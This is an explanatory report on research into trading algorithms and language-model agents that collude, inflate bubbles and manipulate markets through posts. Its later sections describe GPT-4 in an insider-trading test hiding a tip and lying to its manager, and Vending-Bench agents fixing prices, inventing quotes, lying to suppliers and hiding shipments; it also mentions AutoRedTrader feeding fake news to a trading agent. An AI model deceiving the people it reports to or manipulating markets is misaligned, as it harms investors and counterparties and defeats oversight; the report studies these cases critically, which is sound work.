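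Either way, the market worked less well, and prices can lose proportionally more accuracy than the speculators gain in profit. In the example above, a score of 0.75 means that each speculator buys 3.5 units. Its profit rises by 9%, from 16 to 17.5, but the gap between price and value widens by 25%, from 4 to 5. The paper measures how informative prices are by the ratio of the variance of the speculators' orders to that of the noise traders' orders, and this ratio falls by 23%. An earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), notes the paradox that the punishment works only if prices are informative, while the collusion it supports makes them less so.

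Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the economists themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would under competition when each could gain in the short term by cheating at the others' expense. They concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion under the stricter usage of Calvano and colleagues. The investors on the other side lose the same amount whatever it is called, but the mechanism matters when choosing a remedy. Limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

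### Inflating a price together

The speculators described so far only trade less than they would if they were competing. This harms other investors but, unlike spoofing, does not create a false signal. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a second paper by the same three economists, in which algorithms learn to mislead other traders through the price.

The simulated market now includes momentum traders, as well as arbitrageurs with limited means who bet against mispriced assets. The speculators' algorithms also have an explicit planning module. According to Goldstein, this lets them anticipate how a situation will develop, while ordinary Q-learning only reacts to past outcomes. When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy together and push the price up further than the news justifies. Momentum traders follow, and the speculators sell to them as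 the price returns to the true value. Goldstein (2026) describes this unwinding in his conference slides as a "crash-like reversal". The scheme can also run in reverse, starting with a fall in value.

A simple example shows why the speculators gain by acting together. Suppose the price and the true value are both 100, and each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1. Everyone trades at the price that results from that step's orders. Momentum traders buy 2 units for every 3 the price rose in the previous step.

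| Step | Each of two speculators | Momentum traders | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 9 | Do nothing | 118 |
| 2 | Waits | Buy 12 | 130 |
| 3 | Sells 9 | Buy 8 | 120 |

Each speculator buys at 118 and sells at 120, for a profit of 18. A speculator doing this alone would earn only 9, because a smaller initial rise attracts fewer followers. If the momentum traders still hold their 20 units when the price returns to 100, they have lost 520, while the speculators together have made 36. As in Byrd's spoofing experiment, most of the money goes to traders who happened to be on the other side of the trades.

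One of the plan's two weak points is what Dou calls time inconsistency: traders who agreed to build a bubble no longer want to follow the plan once the bubble exists. In the example, a speculator that sells in step 2 instead of waiting gets 121 per unit and makes 27 instead of 18. Its partner, selling one step later, gets 114 and loses 36. If both sell early, the price is 112 and each loses 54, so traders who foresee this may never start building the bubble.

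The other difficulty is that speculators have only a weak way to punish one that doesn't cooperate. In the collusion experiment, an algorithm that cheated lost future profits because its rival began to trade aggressively. With a bubble, the punishment is its collapse, and there isn't much to lose from that until the bubble has grown. If one speculator doesn't do its share of the early buying, no large bubble forms, and the others have little to threaten it with.

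The algorithms overcame both problems with what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". The example suggests how a chain of such triggers could work. A price of 118 after step 1 means that both speculators bought, while 109 would mean that only one did. A price of 130 after step 2 means that both waited, while 121 would mean that one sold early. Each speculator can therefore choose its next move based on whether the price so far fits the joint plan. Goldstein confirms that the mechanism resembles the earlier price triggers but says that it takes more to sustain.

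The algorithms settled on this strategy when momentum trading was strong, without communication or shared intent, Dou reports. Their designers had given them the ability to plan and put traders in the market who could be led. But according to Goldstein, algorithms that merely reacted did not produce the same price path, which suggests that better planning can make an algorithm more harmful.

### Would it happen on a real market?

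Goldstein argues that results from such experiments should apply to real markets better than results from experiments on people do. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two." This is true of a Q-learning table, which contains no information about where its inputs come from. But whether the results apply also depends on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one.

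In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined in detail how the type of Q-learning used by Calvano and colleagues works and found no immediate reason for alarm. They asked for better evidence that such an algorithm could threaten competition in practice. Several features of the trading experiments raise similar doubts.

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second of a 6.5-hour trading day, that would take about three to 8,500 years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their algorithms in simulators, which run much faster than real markets, and that their own computers finished 1,000 runs in at most six hours. However, the two algorithms in each run learned together, whereas rival firms would normally train theirs separately. An algorithm that had learned to punish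 one partner might then meet a competitor that behaved quite differently.

Another problem is that punishment was the main mechanism only when there was very little noise. The standard deviation of noise orders had to be below about 3 units, which is less than 3% of a speculator's typical order (about 110 units under the paper's settings). Few real markets can have so little noise. Over-pruning became the main mechanism above about 20 units, so it is the more realistic of the two.

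But the evidence for over-pruning is also weaker. The algorithms could choose among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one (2.9 to 4.1 units in the example). Two traders who picked at random from that list would score about 0.68 on the collusion scale, not far from the 0.75 that the algorithms reached at low noise, so a high score alone is poor evidence of learned collusion. At low noise, the punishments and the drop to zero without the previous price are much stronger evidence. At high noise, algorithms that had failed to learn much would also earn more than competitors do.

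More competitors, or better ones, might also break up the collusion. In the simulations, collusion weakened as the number of speculators rose towards nine. Dou and colleagues add in their 2024 version that a superior algorithm can disrupt collusion that rests on a learning bias, and that collusion is easier when the algorithms are similar. But when the economists let the algorithms choose a setting that governs how well they learn, the algorithms often settled on less advanced versions, because a race for the better algorithm would have left all of them with little profit.

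Real markets also contain people who think about what algorithms do. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market where humans with private information trade alongside algorithms that learn only from prices. In the model, the most sophisticated humans always earn more than the algorithms, partly because they anticipate how the algorithms will interpret prices and so trade less aggressively to reveal less of their information. When noise trading is heavy, even humans who ignore the information in prices do better than the algorithms. As more algorithms adopt the same strategy, the profit of each falls towards zero.

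This does not refute the collusion results, because the model assumes that no single algorithm trades enough to move the price. In the collusion experiment, a few large speculators already know the asset's value and use algorithms only to decide how much to trade. The papers suggest that the danger is greatest when a few well-informed firms dominate trading in an asset. Many small investors using the same trading bot would more likely compete away their profits.

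More advanced methods may narrow the gap between simulations and real markets. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with neural networks, to train simulated investors in a market with realistic return patterns. The investors behaved broadly like a fully informed rational trader, but their responses could be much smaller. Researchers cannot yet settle the question with data from real exchanges because, as Goldstein points out, they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

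### Language models are worse at coordinating

Most of this evidence comes from algorithms whose only inputs are their own profits and a few numbers. Language-model agents start with a great deal of knowledge about markets and can reason about what others will do. In one test this made coordination harder, although it might be expected to make it easier.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts both kinds of agent into a simulated mutual fund. Each investor decides whether to withdraw early or stay. Staying pays if the fund's investments are sound and most others stay too. If many leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who remain. When the investments were very good or very bad, the right choice was obvious, and both kinds of agent made it. In between, everyone leaving and everyone staying are both stable outcomes,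 so each investor has to guess what the others will do.

Q-learners all learned to stay when the quality of the investment was above a certain threshold and to leave when it was below. Identically prompted copies of a language model formed different beliefs about each other, each supported by a sensible argument, so some stayed and some left. They coordinated much better when each received a slightly different private estimate of the investments' quality. A private estimate also gives an investor a basis for guessing what others have seen, and the models' beliefs about each other became more alike.

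The Q-learners' coordination could also lose them money. When the fund's investments carried a risk of default, they left the fund too often, even when staying would have paid better on average. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after someone who touches a hot stove once and avoids stoves for good. It is closely related to over-pruning. Similar caution raised the algorithms' profits at other people's expense in the trading experiment, but here it caused a run on the fund that reduced the algorithms' own returns as well. One of the researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that Q-learners often "coordinate on the wrong thing".

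The fund game doesn't rule out collusion between language models, because it gave them no chance to punish or reward each other over many rounds. Anand and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents that set prices repeatedly did learn to collude.

### When many algorithms react at once

Algorithms can endanger a whole market without a joint plan. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely, though it had not observed this happening. The planning experiment makes the warning more plausible, because the algorithms there made money from a rise and fall in prices that they had largely caused. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, would interrupt such a crash only after it had begun.

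Danielsson (2024) describes a danger that requires no manipulation. In his model, AI systems process information quickly, rely on the same data, and have more reason to act in a certain way when others do. If they all decide to sell, a crisis arrives faster and does more damage.

Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether language-model traders would behave like this. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did, although they could be led to herd when told explicitly to maximise profit. Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models produced smaller bubbles than people in an experimental market. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) found that traders based on GPT-3.5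 and GPT-4 varied little in their behaviour, while in the mutual fund they disagreed so much that they failed to coordinate.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because herding can mean two things. A trader may copy others against its own judgment, and language models appear to do this less than people. But thousands of traders can also reach the same judgment independently because they run on the same model and read the same news. They could all sell in the same minute, even though each would pass a test of whether it follows the crowd.

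## What happens when a trading agent can also post on social media?

A trading algorithm that can only place orders can mislead people only through prices and order queues. One that can also post on social media can talk up a stock it owns, then sell it to readers who believe the post. When Byrd gave a simulated trader both abilities in 2025, its average profit rose by half, although the paper's figures don't establish that the posts were the reason. Language-model agents in later simulations carried out complete pump-and-dump schemes, but they were following instructions.

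### A trader that also chooses a mood

About every 30 seconds, Byrd's learning agent chose two numbers. One was how many shares to buy or sell, and the agent could hold or owe at most 1,000 shares. The other was its sentiment towards the stock, from −1 to 1. Software translated the sentiment into words such as "extremely negative" or "neutral", and Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, wrote a post in that mood about the latest orders. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

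The learning method was a refined version of the one Tsaknaki and colleagues used. It estimates the value of each action with two networks instead of one and uses the lower estimate, because a single network tends to overestimate the value.

Neither program could have planned a deception by itself. The learner received its holdings, its open orders and the order book as inputs, but no information that its second number controlled a post. Llama received the recent orders and the requested mood, but not the learner's holdings. A pump and dump could only come from the two programs together, much as spoofing in Byrd's earlier simulation came from a sequence of ordinary orders.

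The second trader, the follower, traded about once a minute based on a random sample of recent posts from its feed. A classifier labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The follower added up the confidence scores for each label and traded on the label with the highest total. For example, if it read two negative posts scored 0.7 and 0.6 and one positive post scored 0.9, the negative total would be higher, at 1.3 to 0.9, and it would sell. One more positive post scored 0.95 would raise the positive total to 1.85, and it would buy instead.

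For the rest of the market, Byrd replayed five days of recorded Nasdaq orders for nine securities (eight companies and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500) and filled the feed with more than 500,000 posts that Llama wrote about those orders. Both traders took part in two tests of 180 trials each, or 20 per security. The follower received the learner's posts only in the second test.

### Where the extra profit came from

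The table shows average profits in dollars per day, where a "day" is one hour of trading.

| Security | Learner without posts | Learner with posts | Change for learner | Change for follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 570 | 893 | +323 | +1.06 |
| AMD | 437 | 1,200 | +762 | −7.35 |
| Amazon | 773 | 1,086 | +312 | −57.69 |
| Google | 742 | 299 | −443 | −10.18 |
| Intel | 95 | 117 | +22 | −2.47 |
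| Nvidia | 751 | 1,273 | +521 | +16.15 |
| Palantir | 33 | −15 | −48 | +8.19 |
| SPY | 568 | 1,032 | +464 | +22.45 |
| Tesla | 826 | 1,344 | +518 | +7.78 |
| Average | 533 | 803 | +270 | −2.45 |

The learner's profit rose in seven of the nine securities and by 50% on average, while the follower's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the learner discovered how to steer the follower with its posts.

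In dollars, the follower's extra loss is less than 1% of the learner's gain. The follower did better in five of the nine securities when the learner was posting, and its average result would have improved if Amazon were excluded. Sharing a market with the learner cost the follower far more than the posts did. It made $10.91 a day trading alone and lost $17.30 a day when the learner was present but not posting.

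This doesn't rule out manipulation, because a manipulator can profit at the expense of people who never read its posts. If the follower's purchases pushed the price up a little, the learner could sell to anyone at the higher price. The learner made about 120 decisions an hour. If it had traded 1,000 shares each time, it would have needed less than a quarter of a cent more per share to earn an extra $270. But Byrd reports only profits, not whether the learner's posts became more positive when it held stock or whether prices moved after it posted.

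The learner also added only about two posts a minute, while Byrd generated the others by sampling orders at a rate of 100 a minute. If the follower sampled evenly from all the posts, only about one in fifty that it read came from the learner. Byrd doesn't say whether the learner's posts had priority.

### Could the gain be luck?

Byrd gives no margin of error for the gain, but the averages and standard deviations in the paper are enough to calculate a rough one. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment. For the difference between the two tests, treating all trials as independent, it is:

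standard error = (1/9) × √(sum of s² / 20) ≈ $197

Here s is the standard deviation of the learner's profit for one security in one test, and the sum covers all 18 of these standard deviations. The gain of $270 is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If the posts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. A gain in seven of nine securities is not strong evidence either, since nine coin tosses produce at least seven heads about 9% of the time.

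Both tests used the same five days, so an analysis could compare the learner with itself on the same stock and day. This would remove much of the variation and might strengthen the result, but it requires the results of individual trials, which the tables don't give.

An earlier test by Byrd also shows how much the profits vary. The learner made an average of $164 a day on Tesla when it traded without the follower or posts. It made $826 with the follower but still no posts. That increase of $662 is larger than the $518 increase on Tesla once the posts began.

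The gain also came mostly from fewer bad trials. Averaged across the nine securities, the lower quartile (the level that a quarter of trials fall below) rose from a loss of $783 to a loss of $45, while the upper quartile rose only from $2,025 to $2,124. Posts that reliably moved prices should have helped in good trials too. The gain may instead have come from training failing less often in the second test.

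Even a real effect might not carry over to a new day. The learner practised on an hour of recorded trading, and Byrd measured its profit over the same hour. When it traded alone, it made an average of $518 on that hour but $20 on an unfamiliar half-hour later the same day. Byrd did not report how the posting agent performed on unfamiliar prices.

### Language models told to manipulate

The experiment doesn't show what happens when the trader itself understands language. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) describes a simulator in which language models both trade and write messages. One scenario had two "influencers" meant to attempt manipulation, four followers open to social influence, two value investors and a contrarian. The stock paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so the stock was worth 1.40 / 0.05 =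 $28. Trading started at that price and lasted five rounds.

The influencers first called the stock undervalued. The followers bought it and repeated the claim, and the price reached $30.80, 10% above the stock's value, despite the contrarian's warnings. Then the influencers called the stock overvalued, the followers adopted that view, and the price fell. The second claim was true, but one influencer's private reason for making it was "encouraging selling and driving the price down". The value investors, who sold at the peak, were among the agents that profited.

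This shows that language models can carry out a pump and dump, but not that they would choose to. Lopez-Lira found that the models followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and did not pursue profit unless told to. Byrd's learner, by contrast, had a profit objective and no instructions about how to behave. One of Lopez-Lira's followers came closer to unprompted manipulation. Its role was to be influenced, but it wrote that it wanted to reinforce the bullish mood to encourage more buying. There was no matching market without messages for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 10% rise the messages caused.

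*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su et al., 2026) extended this work to crypto tokens, which real AI accounts have also promoted. The experiment placed ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in a simulated exchange for eight runs of 72 rounds. The researchers prompted a "whale" agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, but the agents chose the wording and timing. In some runs, including the one described here, wallet software checked each trade separately and could block it.

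In the first round, the whale created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to build "community momentum". The promoter publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, but privately planned to sell by round 5. A small investor bought 1.77 million tokens, citing the promoter's analysis. In round 3, the whale and the promoter both announced that they had sold, although the wallet had blocked their sales. They may not have known this, because their prompts did not include the wallet's decisions. The whale sold its 35 million tokens in round 53, after four more blocked attempts.

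The false announcements may even have helped the small investor, who sold half its tokens in response. It ended that round with $9,130 in cash, slightly more than the $8,990 it had before buying, and still owned the other half of the tokens. Li and colleagues therefore describe the sequence as a pump-and-dump pattern without claiming that anyone lost money. They also say the experiment cannot show whether a model would invent the scheme without being told.

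### How many manipulators it takes

Larger simulations suggest that a few manipulators can disrupt a market if their messages travel far enough. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated markets of 100 to 2,000 agents linked by a social network, and varied the share of agents that carried out a pump and dump. They counted a market as collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely while either the price moved far from normal or trading became very difficult.

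With 100 agents, the risk of collapse reached 50% when about five of them, or 4.7%, were manipulators. With 2,000 agents it took about 44, or 2.2%. According to the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their results, the critical share α and the critical number K change with the number of agents N as follows:

α ∝ N^(−0.222) and K ∝ N^0.778

Doubling the size of the market therefore lowers the critical share of manipulators by about 14% but raises the critical number by about 71%. The same number of manipulators does less damage in a bigger market, but the same percentage does more. The exact thresholds depend on how the researchers defined collapse. They chose that definition for the simulator and do not offer it as a guide for regulators.

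The critical share fell when messages could reach more agents, but hardly changed when agents were more inclined to conform. On a real platform, the recommender system largely determines how many people see a post, so how it treats a misleading post may matter more than how gullible each reader is.

### Readers who learn whom to trust

Byrd's follower kept reading the same feed however much it lost, and it knew nothing about who had written a post or what they stood to gain. People often do better. In *Trading on Hearsay*, a laboratory experiment by Halim, Riyanto and colleagues, an informed investor sent messages to others who could trade on them. The readers followed investors with a short horizon and ignored those with a long one, whose messages had no effect on the price. This makes sense if an investor who must sell soon wants the price to reflect good news quickly, while one who can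 wait may prefer to keep buying cheaply.

But people can still be fooled. CRA's *Insider Trading & Market Manipulation Literature Watch* (2026) summarises an experiment by Brian Kluger and Mehmet Saglam in which human traders could send anonymous bullish, neutral or bearish messages. The traders used pump and dumps in about 38% of trading rounds. Manipulators who knew the asset's value earned more than other informed traders, but deception was generally not profitable for uninformed traders. Byrd's learner had practised five times on the same hour it was tested on, so it was in effect an informed trader. It might have gained much less from misleading others if the prices had been unfamiliar.

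Byrd proposes replacing the follower with a second learning agent, which could discover when to ignore the feed. As a precedent, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) studied how simulated traders change their strategies after experiencing price bubbles in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*. An agent reading the feed might limit the damage further by remembering who misled it. In the laboratory experiments of *Let's Chat… When Communication Promotes Efficiency in Experimental Asset Markets*, messages between traders made prices more informative, and posted reputation scores strengthened the effect.

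Replacing the follower with a language model would not be enough to show what people would do. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) gave models the same instructions as human subjects and found that the models did not trade as the humans did. Language models can also be misled in their own ways. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes AutoRedTrader, a system that wrote fake financial news and refined it according to a trading agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 27% changed its trade.

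The model that writes the posts also needs updating. Llama's posts were often confused. One accused other traders of a pump and dump and cited an invented sale of 10,000 shares, and another announced a bet on a falling price while waiting for it to bounce. This confusion didn't hurt the learner, because the follower's classifier measured only tone. A current model's more coherent posts could make a real difference with readers who weigh an argument.

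An older experiment could be adapted to test this on people. In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market*, 12 people traded an asset whose value only three of them knew, while a computer program bought a fixed number of shares and later sold them. When the asset's value was low, the program significantly raised the final price. Researchers could let such a program also post on social media, and assign the mood of its posts at random in half the sessions. If the program earned more only when it chose the moods itself, and this held for prices it had never seen, the posts would be the likely cause.

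## Do language-model agents break market rules when profit is at stake?

Language-model agents have broken market rules for profit in several simulations, and some have lied about it afterwards. The models that ran pump-and-dump schemes in studies by Lopez-Lira and by Li and colleagues were acting out roles from their prompts. Giving an agent an ordinary goal, such as earning a good return, is a better test of which rules it will keep. Recent models seldom place orders that look like spoofing, and many of their breaches in trading tests appear to be mistakes. They lie to suppliers much more readily, and some also readily fix prices with rivals.

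### The insider-trading test

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* describes the best-known experiment, conducted in 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The model could trade, message colleagues and write down its reasoning where, according to its prompt, nobody else would read it.

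The story put the model under pressure. Its manager wrote that the firm needed a much better quarter, its own search for promising trades failed, and a colleague forecast a falling market. Then another employee passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three out of four runs. In about nine out of ten of those runs, it hid the tip from its manager and gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, GPT-4 usually said no.

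GPT-4 probably wasn't confused, because it often wrote in its private reasoning that it had to keep the tip secret. It also made the trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or raised the risk of getting caught. Changing behaviour in response to consequences is one of the tests of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe. Instructions in the prompt also made the trade less frequent, especially when they explicitly prohibited insider trading.

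The researchers wrote this scenario to encourage rule-breaking, so the rate of three in four does not show how often an agent would do the same in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

### Orders that break a rule by mistake

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a wider set of rules. Each agent started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days, trading a single stock. The 30 conditions combined five rulebooks, three objectives and two personalities (conservative and aggressive). Three rulebooks imitated those of the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, while one was deliberately lax and one deliberately strict. The mainland Chinese one, for example, bans short selling, trading more than 10% away from the previous day's closing price, and reselling shares on the day of purchase. The simulated price jumped by about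 15% on the fourth day and fell by about 15% on the seventh, so that agents would run into such limits. Software checked every order and blocked any that broke a rule or that the agent could not afford.

On average, the software rejected 8.9% of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.9% from the Chinese model Kimi K3. Astra's average is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of these counted as a rejection rate of zero. Fable placed no orders in 10.7% of sessions and Kimi in 17.2%. The table gives the published rates and, in brackets, rates corrected for this by dividing each average by the share of sessions with at least one order.

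| Objective in the prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good returns within the rules | 6.9% (13.8%) | 7.2% (10.6%) | 17.6% (23.8%) |
| Maximum profit | 14.1% (19.4%) | 13.6% (13.6%) | 24.7% (24.7%) |
| Profit without detection | 5.7% (11.4%) | 13.6% (13.6%) | 14.5% (19.5%) |
| All three | 8.9% (15.5%) | 11.5% (12.9%) | 18.9% (22.8%) |

When Astra did trade, the software rejected its orders more often than Fable's. The published rejection rates rose for all three models under the prompt for maximum profit, which told agents to "push every boundary", but much of that rise came from agents that would otherwise have stayed out of the market. Kimi's corrected rate hardly changed, and its breaches of market rules fell from 13.6% to 12.3% of orders. Its extra rejections were for reasons such as lacking the necessary cash or shares.

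Telling agents to avoid detection and look for loopholes had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate for Astra and Kimi and raised it for Fable. Luo and colleagues made these comparisons after the experiment, and agents with different objectives faced different price paths, so small differences mean little.

A rejected order is also weak evidence of dishonesty. It earns nothing, so a cunning agent would try to avoid it as carefully as an honest one. One example from an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks much more like incompetence. Under the Chinese rules, the model noted that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then ordered the sale of 900 shares at that price and stated in the same answer that the order complied with every rule. An agent trying to hide the breach would probably not have mentioned it.

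Missing information explains some of the errors, but supplying it barely changed the rejection rates. The prompts did not say, for instance, how many shares the agent had bought that day, although the resale rule depended on it. When Luo and colleagues added all the missing figures, rejections went from 7.7% to 7.8% for Astra and from 12.0% to 12.3% for Fable. These models seem to have the rules available but still fail to apply them to a particular order.

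### Trading with oneself

No agent could have manipulated the price in ReguSim, because orders did not affect it. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in a market with an order book. In some sessions, other traders' quotes moved up when buy orders heavily outnumbered sell orders and down when the reverse was true, so a spoofer could have shifted the price. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had legitimate jobs, either buying 40 lots (standard trading units) cheaply or acting as a market maker. In each 12-minute session, the agent made one decision a minute.

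Surveillance software checked for four patterns. Three involved large or layered orders that the agent cancelled after trading on the other side, as a spoofer would, and neither model triggered an alert for these in 1,680 sessions. The only alerts were for trades in which the agent was both buyer and seller, and all of them occurred during market making. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions with no order checks and no reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions without order checks, 120 of which included the reminder.

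Deliberately trading with oneself is wash trading, a form of manipulation that makes other investors think an asset is in demand. A market maker can also easily do it by mistake. Suppose an agent has an open offer to buy at 100 and the price falls. If it offers to sell at 99 without cancelling the old order, it will buy from itself. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's count to 2 in 30, so the model could mostly avoid the problem when reminded. Software can prevent such trades by rejecting any order that would match one of the agent's own.

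The absence of spoofing is encouraging, but the test would have missed subtler kinds. A simple search program found schedules of split orders that benefited from the moving quotes without triggering any conduct alerts. Nandi and colleagues had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, where a scheme would be most likely to develop. And a language model with 12 decisions per session has little chance to discover spoofing by accident, whereas Byrd's Q-learning agent practised on its market until it learned which actions were profitable.

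Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to spoof. They described the simulator, the order checks and the exact surveillance rules, and asked for schedules that would profit without setting off an alert. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead, but the researchers tried only one wording of the request. Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model, accepted its roles in Li and colleagues' token scheme. A model may recognise a request for spoofing more easily than a role that leads to a pump and dump.

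### Cartels and lies in the vending business

Agents that buy from suppliers and sell to customers have behaved worse than those that only place orders. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs instructs it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

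In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took the instruction literally and recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Inc. reported that it sought a discount from one supplier by citing lower quotes from other distributors, which Andon Labs said it had invented.

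Later Claude models did not simply get better or worse.

| Model, 2026 | Price fixing | Other deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Organised a cartel with all three rivals | Lied to suppliers and rivals |
| Opus 4.8, May | Yes, but less often than earlier models | None found |
| Fable 5, June | The only model to start cartels in five Arena runs | Lied to a supplier about a lower quote |
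| Opus 5, July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Invented competitors' quotes |
| Opus 5.5, September | Considered it about thirty times, never took part | Lied to suppliers |

The models' written reasoning is more revealing than these counts. In one run from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", concluded that the simulation allowed it, then agreed to collude and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

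In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability." Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its messages that tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

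These cartels were fragile, as an economist would expect. In a game that Reece (2026) recounts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle like its competitors, proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The cut took only one cent from its 65-cent margin, and because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, it could win nearly all of its rivals' sales. Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Breaking a truce misleads the rivals that kept to it, but customers benefit when the cartel collapses.

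By September the misconduct had shifted from collusion to lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers but none colluded. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time or its reasoning showed it had made up the number. This excludes most of the innocent errors that dominate the trading tests.

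Opus 5.5 lied about the prices it paid. It was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. On another occasion, it multiplied the prices it really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote a standing instruction in its notes to hide duplicate shipments.

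Lying can win an agent a discount, but an agent can earn a lot without it. The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, made an average of $15,515 and never lied, according to Andon Labs. Opus 5.5 made $9,235. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that honesty increases earnings.

### Price fixing with and without messages

Auctions offer a more controlled test of collusion because the number of traders and the rules of trade are fixed. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise its total profit. The agents could message each other or stay silent, and had no instructions on what to use the messages for.

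Buyers and sellers submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint. If a buyer bids 90, a seller who asks 50 gets 70, and one who asks 80 gets 85. Asking for more is risky because another seller may ask for less and win the buyer. If all the sellers agree to ask at least 80, that risk disappears. The agents made such agreements, and some took turns winning the best trade.

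Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. Among 13 models released by mid-2025, the share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. The share was 71% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, and 26% for DeepSeek V3, which does not. This fits Dou and colleagues' finding that trading algorithms able to plan could sustain schemes that simpler ones could not, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

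The percentages deserve some caution, partly because the judge, o3, was also one of the 13 contestants. In addition, some of the games it marked as collusive involved a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, as when Claude Opus 4 offered to ask 40 if the buyer bid 64. That would be an ordinary bargain outside an auction, but here it let two traders get around the sealed bids and shut out their competitors. This is objectionable, but different from sellers colluding against buyers. The messages in which sellers set a minimum price for each other are harder to excuse.

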